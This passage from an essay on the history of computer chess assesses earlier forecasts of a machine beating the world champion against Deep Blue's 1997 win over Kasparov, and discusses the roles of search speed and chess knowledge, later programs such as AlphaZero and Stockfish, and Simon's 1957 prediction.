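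If "a few years" means about five, the manuscript's forecast falls at the end of 1994, in line with Hsu, Adams and Levy's graph and much earlier than the typical answer in Edmonton. If it means ten, the forecast is close to McCarthy's and to the median.

Marsland's 1991 forecast shows how much the missing match conditions matter. In the panel paper, he dropped his earlier forecast of "never" and expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within 25, a difference of fifteen years. He attributed the early losses mainly to lapses of concentration, which a champion has time to recover from in a long match. He also based his forecast on the speed and memory of low-cost computers, while Hsu based his on a machine with 1,000 custom chips. This probably explains some of the difference between their forecasts.

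### Schaeffer's own view

In 1990 Marsland and Schaeffer published *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, a collection of papers by leading researchers. Thompson (1990) wrote in the preface that the defeat of the world champion was "in sight", and Marsland and Schaeffer agreed in their foreword. They recalled the failed ten-year prediction of 1958, without naming Simon or Newell, and blamed it on a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. They wrote that it "may still take a few years to defeat Kasparov" but that people would inevitably have to concede. The words "a few years" also appear in the manuscript from some months earlier, so Schaeffer may have written them.

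A year later he sounded quite different. In his part of the panel paper by Levinson and colleagues, he wrote that, in his opinion, conventional computer-chess methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He said it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer did not understand at all, even if the machine were made 1,000 times faster. Hsu, who was on the same panel, was planning roughly that speed-up.

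Schaeffer seems to have become less optimistic by 1991, or to have always had doubts that he left out of what he wrote with other people. His doubts that year were about conventional methods, so his statements would be consistent if he expected better methods within a few years. That seems less likely, because in the same piece he complained that hardly anyone was working on them, since making a program 10% faster brought quicker rewards than teaching it to learn. The manuscript's case for an early date also rested largely on faster hardware and deeper search, which he now thought insufficient. Marsland's estimate of 25 years for a match is similarly hard to reconcile with the foreword he had signed.

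Schaeffer still hoped that a computer would beat the world champion soon. He thought such a win would help restore chess as a subject for research on the fundamental problems of artificial intelligence.

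## Did Deep Blue's win in 1997 bear the forecast out?

Schaeffer's hope came true on 11 May 1997, when Kasparov resigned the last game of a six-game match in New York, losing to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. It is less clear whether the result also fulfilled the forecast in "The Game of Chess".

### The machine and its two matches

Deep Blue was the machine that Hsu and his colleagues had been planning in 1990, built with about half as many chess chips as they had intended. Schaeffer (2001) describes it in *A Gamut of Games*, a survey of game-playing programs. Thirty processors of an IBM supercomputer each controlled 16 chips, and each chip could examine more than two million positions a second. The theoretical maximum was therefore about a billion positions a second, but the machine reached only around 200 million. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because the branches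 that one processor can skip depend on the results from the others.

A chip generated moves, searched the last few ply and evaluated the positions it reached. It stored its evaluation function in small tables, which the team could refill with new values before a search. The chip looked up many features of a position at once and added the results. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position.

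An earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the first game. No computer had beaten a world champion under tournament conditions before. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Kasparov then studied the machine's play, found weaknesses, and won three and drew two of the other five games. He won the match 4–2.

For the rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on its chess knowledge. Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. His rating had just reached 2820, his highest so far.

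Kasparov won the first game by giving up material for a better position. In the second, Deep Blue slowly built up pressure until he resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, and he said later that he had never before resigned a drawn position. He also found one of the machine's moves so hard to explain that he hinted a human player had made it. The next three games were draws, although he missed at least one win in the fourth. In the sixth, he made a well-known blunder on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two opening moves in the wrong order.

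That summer the Deep Blue team collected the Fredkin Prize. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had set up this $100,000 award in 1980 for the first program to defeat a world champion in a regulation match (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*).

### Scoring the forecasts

Taking the 1997 match as the event that everyone had in mind, the forecasts did as follows:

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Against May 1997 |
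|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 prediction | November 1957 | by November 1967 | 29½ years too early |
| Levy's graph | 1986 | 1994 | about 3 years too early |
| Hsu, in Edmonton | 1989 | 1994 | about 3 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1989 | within ten years | correct |
| Average answer in Edmonton | 1989 | 2005 | about 8 years too late |
| Levy, in Edmonton | 1989 | 2014 | about 17 years too late |
| Revised forecast | December 1989 | "a few years" | happened after about 7½ years |
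| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The 1957 prediction took about 39½ years to come true, four times as long as Simon had allowed. The revised forecast was far more accurate. Deep Blue won seven and a half years after it was made, which is rather long for "a few", but only five years after the chapter was published, which fits better.

Levy's graph was about fourteen years closer to the actual date than his own judgment. Hyatt's original guess of 2000 was only three years late, but in 1993 he replaced it with a much worse one. Deep Blue's win also proved Schaeffer's 1991 doubts about the conventional method wrong, since Deep Blue was a very fast and carefully tuned version of that method.

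### Had machines overtaken the best human?

The match doesn't exactly fit the wording of the 1957 prediction. Simon had said a computer would be the world's chess champion, but Deep Blue never held the title or played for it. IBM paid for an exhibition match, so the machine did not have to qualify against other challengers. There were also two world champions at the time, because Kasparov had broken away from the international federation in 1993. Karpov held the federation's title, although Kasparov was rated higher.

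Simon could have appealed to his proviso about the rules, and Schaeffer's experience in checkers suggests that the appeal would have had merit. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, earned the right in 1990 to challenge for the human world championship, but the checkers federations refused to sanction the match.

The revised forecast was that machines would overtake the best human player, a claim about strength rather than titles, and six games are poor evidence of strength. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each will win about 39% of their six-game matches, and the rest will be tied. A player rated 100 points lower will still win about one match in ten. Kasparov led by 6½ to 5½ over the two matches combined, though the machine was not quite the same in both.

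The moves provide more data than the results, but not enough to settle which player was stronger. Regan analysed the games with Rybka 3, a strong modern program, and estimated the rating that usually goes with moves of that quality. For 1997 he gets 2850 for Deep Blue, give or take 190 points, and 2585 for Kasparov, give or take 260. The difference of 265 points is smaller than its combined uncertainty of about 320. His figures for 1996 are similar, 2915 against 2610, though Deep Blue lost that match heavily. The method may favour machines, since it measures how closely a player's moves resemble those of another computer.

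Observers disagreed about what the match proved. Chabris (1997), an editor of a chess journal, wrote that it showed Deep Blue to be "one of the greatest chess players of all time". Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. They asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human players, and answered, "No, at least not yet." So Schaeffer, who had made the forecast with Simon, did not think it had come true in 1997.

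More games would have helped answer the question. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM retired Deep Blue. Schaeffer complained in 2001 that the scientific community had been left with a single data point that nobody could repeat.

The evidence came later, from matches with other programs. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz. Kasparov drew two short matches with programs in 2003. But programs scored 16½ points from 24 games against human players at two events in Bilbao in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 a special-purpose machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5½ to ½.

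Late in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Kramnik had just reunited the two world titles, so this time the champion was undisputed. The score slightly overstates the program's advantage, because he overlooked a mate in one in the second game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings to conclude that computers overtook the best human players in the same year, because Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers when the highest rating any person had achieved was Kasparov's 2851.

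Machines were clearly stronger than the best human by the end of 2006, seventeen years after the manuscript, which is too long to count as "a few years". The revised forecast was therefore roughly right about when a machine would beat the champion in a match, but much too early about when machines would be clearly stronger.

### Did the arithmetic work?

The manuscript's rule that each extra ply adds about 100 rating points held up well. The experimental version of Deep Thought that lost to Kasparov in 1989 could search about two million positions a second, so Deep Blue was roughly 100 times as fast. If each ply multiplies the work by between four and eight, the extra speed allows a search 2.2 to 3.3 ply deeper, which adds 220 to 330 points under the rule.

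Kasparov led Deep Thought by between 244 and 350 points in 1989. The rule therefore puts Deep Blue close to Kasparov's level, which fits the result of their two matches, one win each. The fit is worse if Deep Thought's rating was about 2400 on the international scale, as the 350-point gap roughly implies. Greater speed would then raise it only to between 2620 and 2730, and something else would have had to supply the other 90 to 200 points needed to reach Kasparov's 2820.

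Hsu and colleagues' more generous rule, which added 200 rating points for every sixfold increase in speed, overestimated Deep Blue. The machine was about 270 times as fast as the ordinary Deep Thought, so it should have had a rating above 3200 under the rule. A player with that rating would expect to score nearly 5½ out of six against Kasparov. Regan notes that Deep Blue's strength fell between this projection and the much lower one from Berliner's group.

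### Speed or knowledge?

Three months after the match, Simon gave his explanation of the result in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997). He wrote one half with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, and the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote the other. IBM's publicity had focused on the machine's computing power, which Simon and Munakata thought was the wrong emphasis.

They estimated that each extra ply multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five. Doubling its speed between 1996 and 1997 therefore added at most half a ply, or about 50 rating points at the manuscript's rate. But Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the kind of chess it played, and in particular that it seemed to play differently in different types of position. So most of the improvement must have come from knowledge. They divided this into a large store of opening moves, a better evaluation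 function, and an ability to recognise the type of position on the board and change the weights to suit it. A bishop, for instance, might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

The arithmetic is sound, but the premise that the machine had improved by much more than 50 points is weaker. By the Elo formula, going from two points out of six to 3½ is a gain of about 180 rating points. Chance can easily produce a swing that large between two such short matches, and Regan's estimates show no improvement. The argument therefore has to rest on what strong players saw in the games.

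Deep Blue's builders also credited its improvement mainly to better evaluation, though they said the extra speed had helped, according to The New York Times's *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Benjamin had spent months playing the machine and noting what it misjudged. For example, it always exchanged pawns too early when doing so would open a file for its rook. The programmers fixed this by awarding points for a rook on such a file before the file was open, so that the machine would not open it prematurely. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, also calls speed "secondary", though still important, and says he passed up a faster design because it was too risky in the time available.

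Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, gave the positions from the match to Fritz, a program with about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power. Fritz chose the same move 80% of the time within a minute or so, and found most of the remaining moves after six to eight hours. It never found about 1% of the moves. Friedel concluded that the secret lay in the programming. But six hours is 360 times as long as a minute. Fritz found most of the moves it had first missed by computing for longer, so the test is at least as good an argument for speed.

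Simon and Munakata also explained only the machine's progress in the fifteen months before the 1997 win. By February 1996 it was already about 50 times as fast as in 1989 and could take a game from Kasparov. Nobody has shown that the 1997 machine's chess knowledge would have beaten him at Deep Thought's speed. It probably would not have, because many of the moves depended on both knowledge and speed.

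The move that made Kasparov suspicious is a good example. Deep Blue had been about to win material with its queen. It searched for about fifteen minutes, five times its usual allowance, and found that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it switched to a quiet bishop move that kept its advantage without allowing this. Search found the positions where Kasparov had good play, and the evaluation function had to rate them as dangerous. The custom chips further blur the distinction between search and knowledge, since they let the team add knowledge that would have made a program on an ordinary computer far too slow.

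One attempt to give the machine something closer to human knowledge failed. The team adapted a program for finding similarities between genetic sequences, hoping that Deep Blue could match its position to one from a grandmaster's game and use the grandmaster's idea. Simon's chunks are supposed to do roughly the same for a human master. The team gave up because a difference on a single square can change a position completely, which made similarity too hard to define.

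Kasparov's own play matters too. He had always relied on preparing for a machine's weaknesses, but IBM kept its work on the new version secret, and he prepared for the sort of computer he already knew. He chose slow, unfamiliar openings to confuse it, and both his losses came in openings he rarely played.

### When programs learned for themselves

In 1997 most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. Simon and Munakata doubted that this could continue. They wrote that programs would have to learn patterns for themselves, and that pattern recognition would gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main way to build strong systems.

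AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, strongly supported Simon and Schaeffer's view. It started with only the rules and played against itself, using the results to train a neural network that scored positions and suggested which moves to examine. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, searched about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72, so much better judgment evidently made up for searching about a thousandth as many positions.

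Fast search remained in use, though. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could run quickly enough inside an alpha-beta search, and the program became much stronger. By 2024 they had removed the last of the hand-written evaluation rules, so its evaluation of positions was entirely learned. The Stockfish of 2025 still examines millions of positions a second.

Nobody can say exactly how much stronger such programs are than the best human players. AI Impacts gives a rating of 3558 for the top program on the Swedish list in July 2020, compared with a human record of 2882. Schaeffer, in a ChessBase article marking fifty years of computer chess tournaments, put the best programs at almost 4000. The figures can differ so much because programs now play almost all their rated games against each other, so their ratings are not tied to the human scale.

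### "A highly successful exercise in futurology"

Simon still defended his first prediction after Deep Blue's win. In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where he had published it (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded all four of his 1957 predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

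The chess prediction alone shows that this cannot be true of the dates. It is more defensible if it means that Simon identified things computers would eventually do, at a time when they could barely play a legal game of chess. Someone who had answered "never" in 1957 would have been further from the truth than he was. But without the deadline, the prediction loses most of its risk, and Simon is open to Bellman's old complaint that an optimist can always ask for more time.

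The other three predictions had mixed results. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. A person had posed the problem, however, and much more important machine proofs have followed. By the time of Simon's letter, listeners had mistaken music by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but critics disagreed about whether the music had any value of its own. Most theories in psychology never took the form of computer programs or statements about them, though Newell and Simon's work helped make such models important in research on how people think.
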